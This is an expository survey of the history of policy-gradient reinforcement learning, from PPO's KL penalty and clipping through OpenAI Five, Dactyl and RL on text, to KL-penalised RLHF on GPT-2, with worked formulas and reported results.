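This resembles the penalty in the TRPO theory, whose coefficient had been hard to choose, but PPO adjusts β automatically. The user sets a target for the KL divergence, and the program measures the actual value after each update. If the value is more than 1.5 times the target, β doubles for the next update, and if it is less than the target divided by 1.5, β halves. For example, with a target of 0.01 and a β of 1, an update that moves the policy by 0.03 nats raises β to 2. If the next update moves it by 0.012, β stays at 2. Schulman and colleagues chose 1.5 and 2 by judgement and found that the algorithm was not very sensitive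 to them. An update can still overshoot the target, because β is corrected only afterwards, but they rarely saw this.

This version is older than the clipped one. Abbeel and Schulman presented PPO in a tutorial at a machine learning conference in 2016, and Schulman published code the same year. When the PPO paper came out, Heess, TB and colleagues at DeepMind were already using this version in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017). They spread the work over many machines, each of which ran its own copies of the task and calculated its own gradients. Averaging these gradients and applying them together worked better than updating the policy from each machine at different times, as OpenAI also found with A2C.

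DeepMind's version had two further safeguards. An extra penalty applied when the KL divergence passed twice its target, and training on the batch stopped at four times the target. It performed about as well as TRPO on a two-legged walker, a humanoid and an arm task that required remembering where the target had been. It also took less time than DeepMind's A3C with the same number of machines, though Heess and colleagues cautioned that the programs came from different code bases, which makes the timings hard to compare.

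They then trained the walker, a four-legged body and the humanoid on obstacle courses that changed in every episode, with a reward mainly for forward speed. The walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms, although the reward had no term for either. The humanoid was much less dependable. Runs with identical settings but different random starts produced very different gaits, some awkward.

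### The full loss and the training loop

When the policy and the critic share layers, one objective has to train both. PPO combines three terms:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[L_t^{CLIP}(\theta) - c_1\big(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{targ}\big)^2 + c_2\,S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\right]$$

The second term is the critic's squared error against a target return calculated from the batch. The third is the entropy bonus from A3C. In the Atari experiments, c₁ was 1 and c₂ was 0.01. The main robot experiments used separate networks for the policy and the critic, and no entropy bonus.

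Training repeats four steps:

1. Several copies of the current policy, called actors, each play for a fixed number of time steps.
2. The program calculates an advantage for every action with GAE, cut off at the end of the segment, and stores the probability that the policy gave to each action.
3. It splits the batch into random *minibatches* and takes a gradient step on each. One pass through the whole batch is an *epoch*, and the program makes several.
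4. It discards the data, and the new policy becomes the old policy for the next round.

For the robots, each segment was 2,048 time steps, split into minibatches of 64 and reused for ten epochs. This gave 32 gradient steps per epoch and 320 per segment, where TRPO would have taken one carefully calculated step. For Atari, eight actors played 128 steps each, and three epochs with minibatches of 256 gave only 12 gradient steps per batch. The clipping band was also narrower for Atari, starting at ε = 0.1. Both the band and the learning rate shrank to zero during training.

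PPO requires a small change to the code of an ordinary policy gradient program. The new loss replaces the old one, and a loop repeats the gradient steps.

### Tests on simulated robots

Schulman and colleagues first compared the possible objectives on seven MuJoCo tasks, including the hopper, the swimmer and the two-legged walker. Each run lasted a million time steps, as many as TRPO had used for a single policy update on the hopper task in 2015. They ran every setting three times on each task and rescaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1.

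| Objective | Settings | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | Target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |
| No clipping or penalty | | −0.39 |

The last row shows that repeated steps on the unrestricted surrogate are harmful. Its negative average comes mostly from one task, the running cheetah, where the trained program did far worse than a random one.

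The choice between the restrictions is less clear. Clipping at 0.2 has the best score, but clipping at 0.3 does worse than two of the four fixed penalties. Each average covers 21 runs, only three per task, and the paper does not indicate how much the runs varied. The researchers also chose each objective's best setting on the same tasks they used to compare the objectives. They wrote that a fixed β is not sufficient, but β = 3 scored within 0.02 of the best adaptive penalty.

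"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" then compared clipped PPO with tuned versions of TRPO, A2C, A2C with a trust region, an ordinary policy gradient method with an adaptive step size, and a gradient-free policy search method. PPO did better than the others on almost all of the seven tasks. This is good evidence that the simpler algorithm performed at least as well as TRPO on small simulated robots, at least over a million timesteps of training. The comparison used ε = 0.2, which had been the best setting in the first test on the same tasks, so the results may somewhat overstate PPO's advantage.

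"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" demonstrated PPO by training a three-dimensional humanoid to run, turn towards a moving target, and get up from the ground while cubes flew at it. These runs used 32 or 128 actors and 15 epochs per batch, and were not compared with other algorithms.

### ACER and the Atari games

On Atari, PPO's strongest competitor was actor-critic with experience replay (ACER), which Wang and colleagues had developed at DeepMind. Like PPO, ACER reduces wasted data, but it goes much further by storing old play and learning from it long after the policy has changed.

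Data collected under an older policy must be reweighted to account for the change in policy. The exact weight is the product of the probability ratios of all the actions in a trajectory, which can become very large. Twenty actions with a ratio of 1.5 each give a weight of more than 3,300. ACER instead uses the ratio of one action at a time and caps it at a fixed value. If the old policy took an action 1% of the time and the current policy takes it 50% of the time, the ratio is 50, and a cap of 10 gives the stored data a fifth of the weight they should have. ACER makes up the other four fifths with the critic's estimate of how good the action is, which keeps the average gradient correct as long as the critic is accurate.

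ACER's critic estimates the value of each action, not just of each state. It learns with Retrace, which also uses capped ratios to correct multi-step returns from old data.

ACER also has a trust region, but it requires less computation than TRPO's. ACER keeps a running average of its past policies. Before each update, it checks whether the gradient would push the network's output probabilities too far from this average, and removes any excess. This uses a short formula and doesn't require a Fisher matrix. Wang and colleagues also considered a KL penalty in the objective, but found it more sensitive to its settings.

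ACER's cap and PPO's clipping look alike but serve different purposes. ACER caps a sample's weight and then corrects for the part it cut off, so that it can use data from much older policies. PPO makes no such correction. It drops samples whose probability has already moved far enough, and it uses only data from the current round.

On 57 Atari games, ACER needed far less play than A3C and came close to the best deep Q-learning methods. Schulman and colleagues compared ACER with PPO and A2C on 49 games, running each algorithm three times per game for ten million time steps per run, and counted the games in which each algorithm had the highest average score.

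| Games won | PPO | ACER | A2C | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over all of training | 30 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward over the last 100 episodes | 19 | 28 | 1 | 1 |

PPO usually learned faster than ACER, but ACER more often ended up with the better policy. In some games, one algorithm far outscored the other. PPO scored 9,929 in Kangaroo to ACER's 50, and 5,009 in Zaxxon to ACER's 29. ACER scored 37,802 in Gopher to PPO's 2,933, and about four times PPO's score in Video Pinball. In Enduro, PPO scored 758, while A2C and ACER both scored 0. A2C had also learned little from Enduro's true score in the experiments with human comparisons. The Atari comparison did not include TRPO.

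OpenAI announced in July 2017 that PPO had become its default reinforcement learning algorithm because it was easy to use and performed well. It described ACER as far more complicated, since ACER needs a store of old data and corrections for it, and as only marginally better on Atari. This understated ACER's lead, since it won nine more games than PPO on final performance. The argument for PPO was that it came close to the best results on Atari, also did well on robots, and required only a small change to existing programs. OpenAI released code for PPO and TRPO with the announcement, and later added code for ACER and a version of PPO for graphics processors that ran about three times as fast on Atari.

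### OpenAI Five

All of these tests used small networks and short runs. The first large test was Dota 2, an online game in which two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a program, OpenAI Five, to play it. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which the program makes about 20,000 decisions, each with 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. It can see only the parts of the map near its own team.

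The policy was a 159-million-parameter recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next. It shared most of its parameters with the critic, an arrangement TRPO could not easily handle. A separate copy of the policy controlled each of the five heroes. The copies played 80% of their games against the latest version of themselves and the rest against older versions. Training ran on and off for 180 days between June 2018 and April 2019, using up to 1,536 graphics processors just to compute gradients. Each gradient step averaged over as many as 2.9 million time steps, compared with 64 in the robot tests of 2017.

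In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of these games, which counted as wins for the program, but it also won 99% of the games that people played to the end. The program could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and it followed hand-written rules for some decisions, such as which items to buy.

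The reward was hand-written too, whereas Christiano's group had learned theirs from people's choices. Team members who knew the game gave points for things like killing enemy heroes and collecting resources, as well as for winning, and subtracted the points the opposing team earned. The extra points were important for training because a reward for winning alone would arrive only once in 20,000 decisions.

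The core of PPO stayed the same, with a clipping range of 0.2 and λ = 0.95. The biggest change was in how the program collected and used data. In the original loop, all the actors stop while the policy updates. Because a game of Dota could take two hours, the program instead ran the machines that played and the machines that calculated gradients at the same time. Early in the project, the machines that played sent in data only after a game ended. By then the data were hours old, the policy had changed by thousands of gradient steps, and the resulting updates were often useless or harmful. In the final system, these machines sent in data and fetched a new policy about once a minute.

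Berner and colleagues measured the effect of old data in smaller runs, each covering about the first week of training. The program published a new version of its policy every 32 gradient steps. Data about eight versions old, generated only minutes earlier, slowed learning considerably.

The Dota researchers also tested reusing data. The 2017 experiments had gone through each batch between three and 15 times. In the Dota tests, using each sample two or three times made learning about half as fast, and using it eight times could prevent the program from learning to play competently at all. The final system aimed to use each sample once, so it gained almost nothing from the ability to reuse data, which had been PPO's main advantage over A2C in 2017. The ratio and the clipping may still have helped, because the policy had usually been updated by some tens of gradient steps by the time its data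 arrived, but the researchers did not test this.

The program also differed from usual practice in limiting the gradient for each parameter separately, to prevent unusually large steps, and in using much longer time horizons. The discount γ rose until the program took account of rewards up to 14 minutes ahead. In a separate test, lengthening the horizon made a trained program win more often, until the gains stopped somewhere between 6 and 12 minutes.

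OpenAI changed the network, the inputs or the game rules more than twenty times during training and carried the existing policy over each time. To check whether this had made the program weaker, the team trained a new one from scratch in the final setup. The new program took two months and about a fifth of the computation used for the old one, and beat it in over 98% of games.

In the Dota project, PPO kept improving a policy for months without collapsing, on a network about 20,000 times as large as the largest policy in the 2015 TRPO robot tests. This does not show that PPO was the best choice for Dota, because nobody ran a full-scale comparison, which would have been unaffordable. The team had considered Q-learning, evolutionary methods and other policy gradients early on, and PPO was the first to make any progress.

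### The Dactyl robot hand

OpenAI used the same program for a robot hand, in a system called Dactyl. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, 2018) trained a policy to turn a block in the palm of a five-fingered hand until it matched a target position, then repeat this with a new target. The reward was the reduction in the angle left to turn, plus 5 for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block.

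The policy learned entirely in simulation. The real hand differs from any simulation of it, so the researchers randomly varied the simulated friction, weights, sizes and delays between episodes. The policy had a memory, which let it infer the properties of the hand and block from the first few seconds. A pool of 384 machines with 6,144 processor cores produced about two years of simulated experience per hour, and one machine with eight graphics processors calculated the updates. Learning the task took around 100 years of simulated experience, or 50 hours of real time.

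Andrychowicz and colleagues used the distributed PPO program from OpenAI Five without modification and reported that it needed little tuning. The clipping band was again 0.2 and λ again 0.95. They changed the networks, separating the policy from the critic and giving the critic information that the real hand could not measure reliably, such as the speed of the block. This is possible because the critic is used only in training, not on the finished robot.

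They also gave each of the 20 joint commands 11 fixed settings instead of a continuous range, which worked much better. Q-learning could not compare all 11²⁰ combinations, but the policy network only has to output 11 probabilities for each command, 220 numbers in total, because the program picks each command's setting separately.

In simulation, the policy typically completed 50 turns in a row, the most the test allowed. On the real hand, the median was 13 over ten trials, with a range of 1 to 50. The median fell to 11.5 when cameras, rather than a motion-tracking system, located the block. With the wrist locked, it rose to 28.5.

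Success on the real hand depended on randomising the simulations. A policy trained by the same algorithm without randomisation mastered the simulated task after only about three years of simulated experience, but its median score on the real hand was zero.

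## Reinforcement learning on text before large pretrained models, 2015 to 2019

Researchers in translation and summarisation took up reinforcement learning in the same years that TRPO and PPO appeared, but they mostly used REINFORCE or an actor-critic method. For most of this period their reward was an automatic score, not a person's judgement.

### Text as a sequence of actions

A network that generates text produces one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) treated this as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the text so far, plus the article or foreign sentence that the network is working from. The action is the next token, and the network is the policy. The reward comes only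 at the end, when a program compares the finished text with one that a person wrote.

The vocabularies in this work ranged from about 7,000 to 50,000 tokens, compared with the 18 actions of an Atari joystick. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) calculated that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible translations of 20 tokens, of which their program could try only one for each source sentence.

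In other ways, text is easier to work with than a game or a robot. Adding a token to a text always gives the same new text, so the transitions are known and the program needs no simulator. The program can also return to any earlier point in a sentence by deleting what follows, whereas TRPO's vine scheme needed a simulator that could be reset to earlier states. Episodes are also short. Ranzato's group worked with headlines of about 10 words and translated sentences of about 18, while a game of Dota takes 20,000 decisions.

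Text also offers a good starting policy, because a network can first learn to predict the next word in human writing. Ranzato and colleagues measured this advantage by *perplexity*, roughly the number of plausible choices for each next word. It was 50 for one trained network and would be about 10,000 for an untrained one. A 10-word headline would therefore have about 10¹⁷ plausible candidates with the trained network and 10⁴⁰ with the untrained one. The researchers never got REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time from an untrained network.

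Starting from a pretrained network also limits what the program can discover. REINFORCE learns only from text that the policy produces, so a better word that the pretrained network almost never picks is rarely rewarded. Choshen and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, argued that training would therefore be very slow and would concentrate probability on words that were already likely. They suspected that this concentration explained the improvements in translation scores. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this idea by deliberately varying how concentrated the output distribution was. Scores improved even without extra concentration, so concentration cannot fully explain the improvements.

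### Training on BLEU and ROUGE

Ordinary supervised training has two faults that reinforcement learning might correct. First, the network is trained to predict each word from the correct earlier words, but when it generates text, it predicts from its own earlier words, so its mistakes accumulate. Ranzato's group called this *exposure bias*. Second, the network is trained to get each word right, while researchers judge the whole text, usually with one of two automatic scores.

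BLEU, the usual score for translations, measures how many of the output's words and short phrases appear in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, measures how much of a reference summary reappears in the output. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", the output "mat the on sat cat the" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 and a ROUGE-2 of zero. BLEU and ROUGE have no gradient, but REINFORCE can still train a model to raise either score because it doesn't need the gradient of the reward.

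After supervised training, Ranzato and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning gradually. They first applied REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each text and kept supervised training for the rest, then extended REINFORCE toward the start in steps until it covered the whole text. BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73 on German-to-English translation, and ROUGE-2 rose from 13.01 to 16.22 on headline generation. But the gains were partly specific to the score used as the reward. When the headline model was trained on ROUGE, its BLEU was 5.80, below the 8.16 from supervised training alone.

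A year later, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, compared such gains with human ratings. They first trained their network on human translations until it stopped improving, then optimised a score similar to BLEU, with a little supervised training mixed in for stability. This second stage raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight English-to-French networks from 40.35 to 41.16. People fluent in both languages rated translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average rating went from 4.46 before the second stage to 4.44 after it.

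The researchers gave three possible reasons: too few sentences, too small a gain in BLEU for people to notice, or a mismatch between BLEU and quality. In the same test, the best phrase-based system, an older kind of translation program from another group, had a BLEU of 37.0 and a rating of 3.87. Going by the gap between that system and Google's, another 0.81 BLEU should have raised the rating by about 0.14 points. A gain that small might not show up in a test of 500 sentences, so the result does not prove a mismatch between BLEU and quality. Because of the doubt, Wu's team left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

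Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, got a much clearer result. Their program writes two summaries of each article, one by sampling from the policy (yˢ) and one by always taking the most probable token (ŷ). It then minimises

$$L_{RL} = \big(r(\hat y) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_t \ln p(y^s_t\,|\,y^s_1,\ldots,y^s_{t-1},x)$$

where r is the ROUGE-L score and x is the article. If the sampled summary scores higher than the other one, every token in it becomes more likely. The second summary serves as the baseline, so the program needs no critic.

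This raised ROUGE but made the summaries much harder to read. One summary of a motor racing report ended in fragments such as "In. . . And. ." and still had a ROUGE-1 of 50, while the summary from supervised training had 41.6. Paulus's team then combined reinforcement learning and supervised training in one objective, reasoning that predicting human-written summaries would keep the language natural. For 100 news articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

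| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The method with the highest ROUGE score had the lowest human ratings. The combined objective had the highest human ratings, but it requires a human-written summary for every training article.

### KL control

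Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, found a way to keep what a network had learned from data without going back to the data. They trained a network to predict human-made sequences, froze one copy of it and trained another with reinforcement learning. The frozen copy is the *prior*, p, and the new policy, q, maximises

$$L(q) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r(\tau)]}{c} - D_{KL}\big[q(\tau)\,\|\,p(\tau)\big]$$

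where τ is a whole sequence, r is its reward and c sets how much the prior counts. The approach is known as *KL control*. For a single token a in state s, the program receives

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \ln p(a|s) - \ln \pi(a|s)$$

The second term favours tokens that are likely under the prior. The third favours variety because it is larger for tokens that the new policy rarely chooses.

The best possible policy has a simple form. The objective equals a constant minus the KL divergence between q and

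$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/c}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, so q\* is the optimum. Suppose the prior plays a dull melody 90% of the time and a lively one 10% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, the best policy plays the lively one 45% of the time. With c = 0.25 this rises to 86%, and with c = 2 it falls to 15%. Without the prior, the best policy would play nothing else. A sequence that the prior considers impossible stays impossible, whatever its reward.

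TRPO also limits a KL divergence, but it measures the divergence from the previous policy, which changes with every update, so many small updates can take the policy far from where it started. KL control uses a fixed prior instead. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) later used this kind of penalty with PPO.

Jaques's team first tried the method on melodies, using three forms of Q-learning. The prior was trained on 30,000 songs, and the reward came from textbook rules of composition, such as staying in key. In the prior's melodies, 63.3% of notes were part of a run in which the same note was played over and over. After reinforcement learning, at most 0.03% were. The share of notes in a recognisable motif rose from 5.9% to between 69% and 76%. But the model trained with one of the three forms played 28.7% of its notes out of key, compared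 with 0.1% for the prior.

When the researchers removed the prior and trained on the rules alone, the frozen network gave the resulting notes an average probability of about 1 in 38, the same as if all 38 possible actions were equally likely. By that measure, the program's output no longer reflected the songs it had learned from. In 192 comparisons, listeners clearly preferred the melodies from all three forms to those of the original network. They did not hear any melodies from a network trained without the prior, so the study doesn't establish that the prior made the music more pleasant.

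A prior does not fix a bad reward either. In a second experiment, the program wrote the chemical formulas of possible drugs, and at first it exploited the reward by repeating a one-letter molecule or writing long chains of carbon. Carbon is very common in real molecules, so the prior did little to discourage the chains. The researchers had to add penalties for both behaviors. The share of valid molecules then rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but a measure of how drug-like they were fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

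*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the same objective to chatbots with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. The researchers collected people's conversations with more than 40 chatbots over several months and trained on this fixed set, so they could test a chatbot before releasing it to the public. The rewards came from people's reactions, such as cheerful replies, longer conversations and more words typed.

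Q-learning has particular trouble with stored data because it picks the word with the highest estimated value. Among 20,000 noisy estimates, the highest is often an error about a word that rarely occurs in the data. A program that talks to people can correct the error by trying the word, but one that learns only from stored conversations can't. The prior helps by steering the program towards words that people actually use. In live conversations, the new method did significantly better than earlier methods for learning from stored data.

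### Human ratings of translations and summaries

Nguyen's group studied whether users' quick ratings could improve a translation program without reference translations. They simulated the ratings by making each sentence's BLEU score coarser, noisier, or consistently too harsh or too generous. They based the noise on real ratings of 7,200 sentences, in which a translation averaging 50 out of 100 could easily get individual ratings anywhere from 20 to 80.

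They trained the program with A2C. With accurate ratings, one pass through the training sentences raised average sentence-level BLEU by 2.82 points for German and 1.08 for Chinese. Adding as much noise as human ratings contain reduced these gains by about 30%, and ratings limited to 0 or 1 still produced a gain of at least one point. These results were encouraging, but the simulated users all scored translations by BLEU, and their random errors averaged out over many sentences.

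Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used about 148,000 ratings that customers of the shopping site eBay had given to translated product titles on a five-star scale. The ratings were too unreliable to produce a significant improvement. The translations did improve with indirect feedback, which came from customers' behaviour when they searched for products in another language.

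In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler then collected ratings under better conditions. Sixteen students rated 800 translations from German on a five-point scale, and fourteen others compared the same translations in 400 pairs. Agreement between raters was 0.23 for the five-point ratings and 0.24 for the comparisons, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Correcting for each rater's tendency to be strict or generous raised agreement on the five-point ratings to 0.28. Individual raters were more consistent with their own earlier judgments when comparing translations than when rating them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

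These results cast some doubt on the belief, shared by Christiano's group, that people are more consistent when they compare outputs than when they score them. Kreutzer and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, later objected that nobody had checked the reliability of the comparisons used in the best-known work on learning from preferences.

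The 2018 study also trained reward models, using the Bradley–Terry formula for the comparisons and direct prediction for the ratings. Training the translation program directly on the 800 ratings raised its BLEU score from 27.0 to 27.5, while training it with a reward model raised the score to 27.8 using comparisons and 28.1 using ratings. A reward model helps because it can score any number of new translations. The researchers also made the program sample cautiously so that it would not produce translations unlike those the reward model was trained on.

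The experiment is weaker evidence for human feedback than the figure of 800 rated translations suggests. To prevent overfitting, about four in five of the reward model's training batches came from another 90,000 translations with scores based on BLEU. The final test also used automatic scores, not human ratings. Ratings may have outperformed comparisons partly because there were 800 rated translations but only 400 pairs.

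Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, did ask people to judge the result. They started with existing ratings, by five people each, of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of only 0.29 with these ratings, and 61% of the summaries it picked out as good were not. The best reward model reached 0.51. It represented the article and the summary using BERT, a network that Google had pretrained on large amounts of text. The same design with a text encoder trained on the ratings reached only 0.32, so most of the improvement over ROUGE-1 came from pretraining.

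Böhm's reward model did slightly better when trained with the Bradley–Terry formula than when trained to predict the ratings directly, the opposite of Kreutzer's result. But Kreutzer's group had compared two kinds of judgement. Böhm's group derived its preferences from the ratings, which gave up to ten pairs per article, so it was comparing two ways of using the same judgements.

They then replaced the ROUGE reward in an existing summarisation program with the learned one. ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2, while the average human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20. The new version got the higher rating on 75% of articles and the old one on 15%. Only three people rated the summaries, which covered 20 articles, but the difference was statistically significant.

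Some summaries still contained factual errors. One article reported that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent Floyd Mayweather was late, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. The program used reinforcement learning only to choose which sentences to include. A separate network, trained with supervised learning, rewrote them, so the human ratings did not affect the wording.

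## GPT-2 fine-tuned from human preferences, 2019

In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI went further than Böhm's group by applying reinforcement learning to a model that generates every word itself. They started with GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next token in text from millions of web pages. They trained a reward model on people's choices between GPT-2's outputs, then used PPO to train GPT-2 to score higher on that reward model. They were the first to combine a pretrained language model, a reward model learned from human comparisons, and PPO.

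This version of GPT-2 had 774 million parameters, about five times as many as OpenAI Five. In two of the four tasks, the model continued a book excerpt by up to 24 tokens, and people judged how positive the result was in one task and how vividly descriptive it was in the other. The other two tasks were summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and summarising posts from Reddit. The Reddit dataset is called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), after the label that users put on summaries of their own posts.

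### Learning a reward from four-way choices

For each prompt, labellers hired through Scale AI saw four outputs and picked the best. Reading an article takes much longer than reading one more summary, so showing four summaries instead of two yields more information for each article read. An earlier version of the project asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the policy's outputs changed.

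If b is the chosen output, the reward model r minimises

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

where x is the prompt and y₀ to y₃ are the four outputs. With only two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If the four scores are 1, 0, 0 and −1, the model predicts that people will pick the first output 53% of the time and the last 7% of the time. The loss is 0.63 if the labeller picks the first and 2.63 if the labeller picks the last. A model that gives all four the same score has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, whatever the choice.

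The reward model began as a copy of the language model with a new, random final layer that outputs a single score, so it started with what GPT-2 had learned about language, much as Böhm's reward model started from BERT. The researchers trained it on each label only once, to avoid overfitting, and rescaled it so that its scores for the starting model's outputs had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

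Ziegler et al. also tried to make the policy and the reward model share one network, but this did not work. The policy trained on two million outputs and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels. To keep pace with the policy's training, the reward model would have had to go through its labels many times, and it would have overfitted.

### One reward, worked through

PPO did not train on the score alone. Ziegler's group subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

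$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

Here π is the policy and ρ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from which reinforcement learning starts. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the KL divergence of π from ρ, so β sets how much each nat of divergence reduces the reward. The idea of penalizing this divergence came from the work on KL control by Jaques's group.

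Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reconstructs OpenAI's program from its released code, includes a small example in which the prompt is "usually" and the response is ", he would". The table shows how one training step changes the probability of each token. The last column assumes a reward model score of 0.4 and a β of 0.15, the initial value in the code for the two continuation tasks.

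| Token | Reference model | Policy | Log ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | 3.61% | 2.59% | −0.33 | +0.050 |
| he | 0.68% | 0.65% | −0.04 | +0.006 |
| would | 2.09% | 3.94% | +0.64 | 0.4 − 0.095 = 0.305 |
| Whole response | | | 0.26 | 0.361 |

The reward model scores the whole response, so PPO receives the score only at the last token. The penalty applies to each token, which helps PPO identify which tokens caused the drift. The first two tokens get a small bonus because the policy now picks them less often than the reference model would. A single response can also get a bonus overall, but the average penalty can't be negative because KL divergence is never negative.

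Two runs with the same β sometimes ended up at very different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, the researchers therefore fixed a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{target}}{\text{KL}_{target}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

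If the target KL divergence is 6 nats and the measured value is 9, the policy is 50% over target. The controller caps this error at 20% and raises the penalty coefficient β by 2%, for example from 0.15 to 0.153. At that rate β takes 35 batches to double, whereas PPO's own adaptive penalty could double its coefficient after a single update.

The KL target was 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for positive text. At 10 nats, the policy's outputs are about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model on a geometric average, which is a factor of only about 1.5 per token over 24 tokens. For summaries, the researchers kept β fixed at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit.

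### Why clipping was not enough

A further penalty is useful because PPO's clipping, like TRPO's limit, restrains the policy only within one update at a time. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 1%, and each batch makes it 1.2 times as likely, the most that clipping encourages. After 25 batches its probability is 95%, although every update stayed within the clipping range. Training on the continuation tasks took about 2,000 batches.

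The reference penalty measures how far the policy has moved in total from the reference model. For the same token, the log ratio has grown to ln 95, or about 4.55, so with β at 0.15 the penalty subtracts 0.68 from the reward each time the policy picks that token.

Hugging Face ran OpenAI's original code and measured the size of the individual steps. In the first two passes over the training data, the policy moved by about 0.0004 nats per token, and clipping affected about one token in 200. A target of 6 nats for a 24-token continuation allows 0.25 nats per token in total, more than 600 times as much.

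The two limits also prevent different errors. A trust region keeps the surrogate objective reliable, which would be necessary even with a perfect reward. The reference KL penalty is needed because the reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data, and the policy can reach such text through small updates as easily as through large ones. Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep outputs varied, as an entropy bonus does. On the continuation tasks, where people judged only style, they needed it to keep the text coherent and on topic.

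Sources differ on whether to call the reference penalty a trust region. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it "the trust region of RLHF". The name has some basis, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a penalty with a suitable coefficient is equivalent to a fixed limit on the divergence from the reference model. But unlike TRPO's trust region, this one stays fixed around the reference model throughout training. *OR Else* (2026) distinguishes the penalty from a trust region, and adds that clipping does not impose a formal trust region either.

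### The best policy under the penalty

For a given β, the best possible policy has the same form as in the earlier work on melodies:

$$\pi_{opt}(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With the β of 0.1 used for news, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of an output, relative to one that scores one standard deviation lower, by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With the Reddit value of 0.03, the factor is about 3 × 10¹⁴. Such small penalties put the optimum very far from GPT-2, so the distance the policy actually moved depended on the length of training as well as on β.

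Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an instance of Bayes's rule. The reference model is a prior belief about what text to produce, the reward is evidence, and the best policy is the updated belief. Training moves the policy towards this updated belief. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single output with the highest score. This is undesirable because the model would give the same answer every time, and Korbak's group stressed that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

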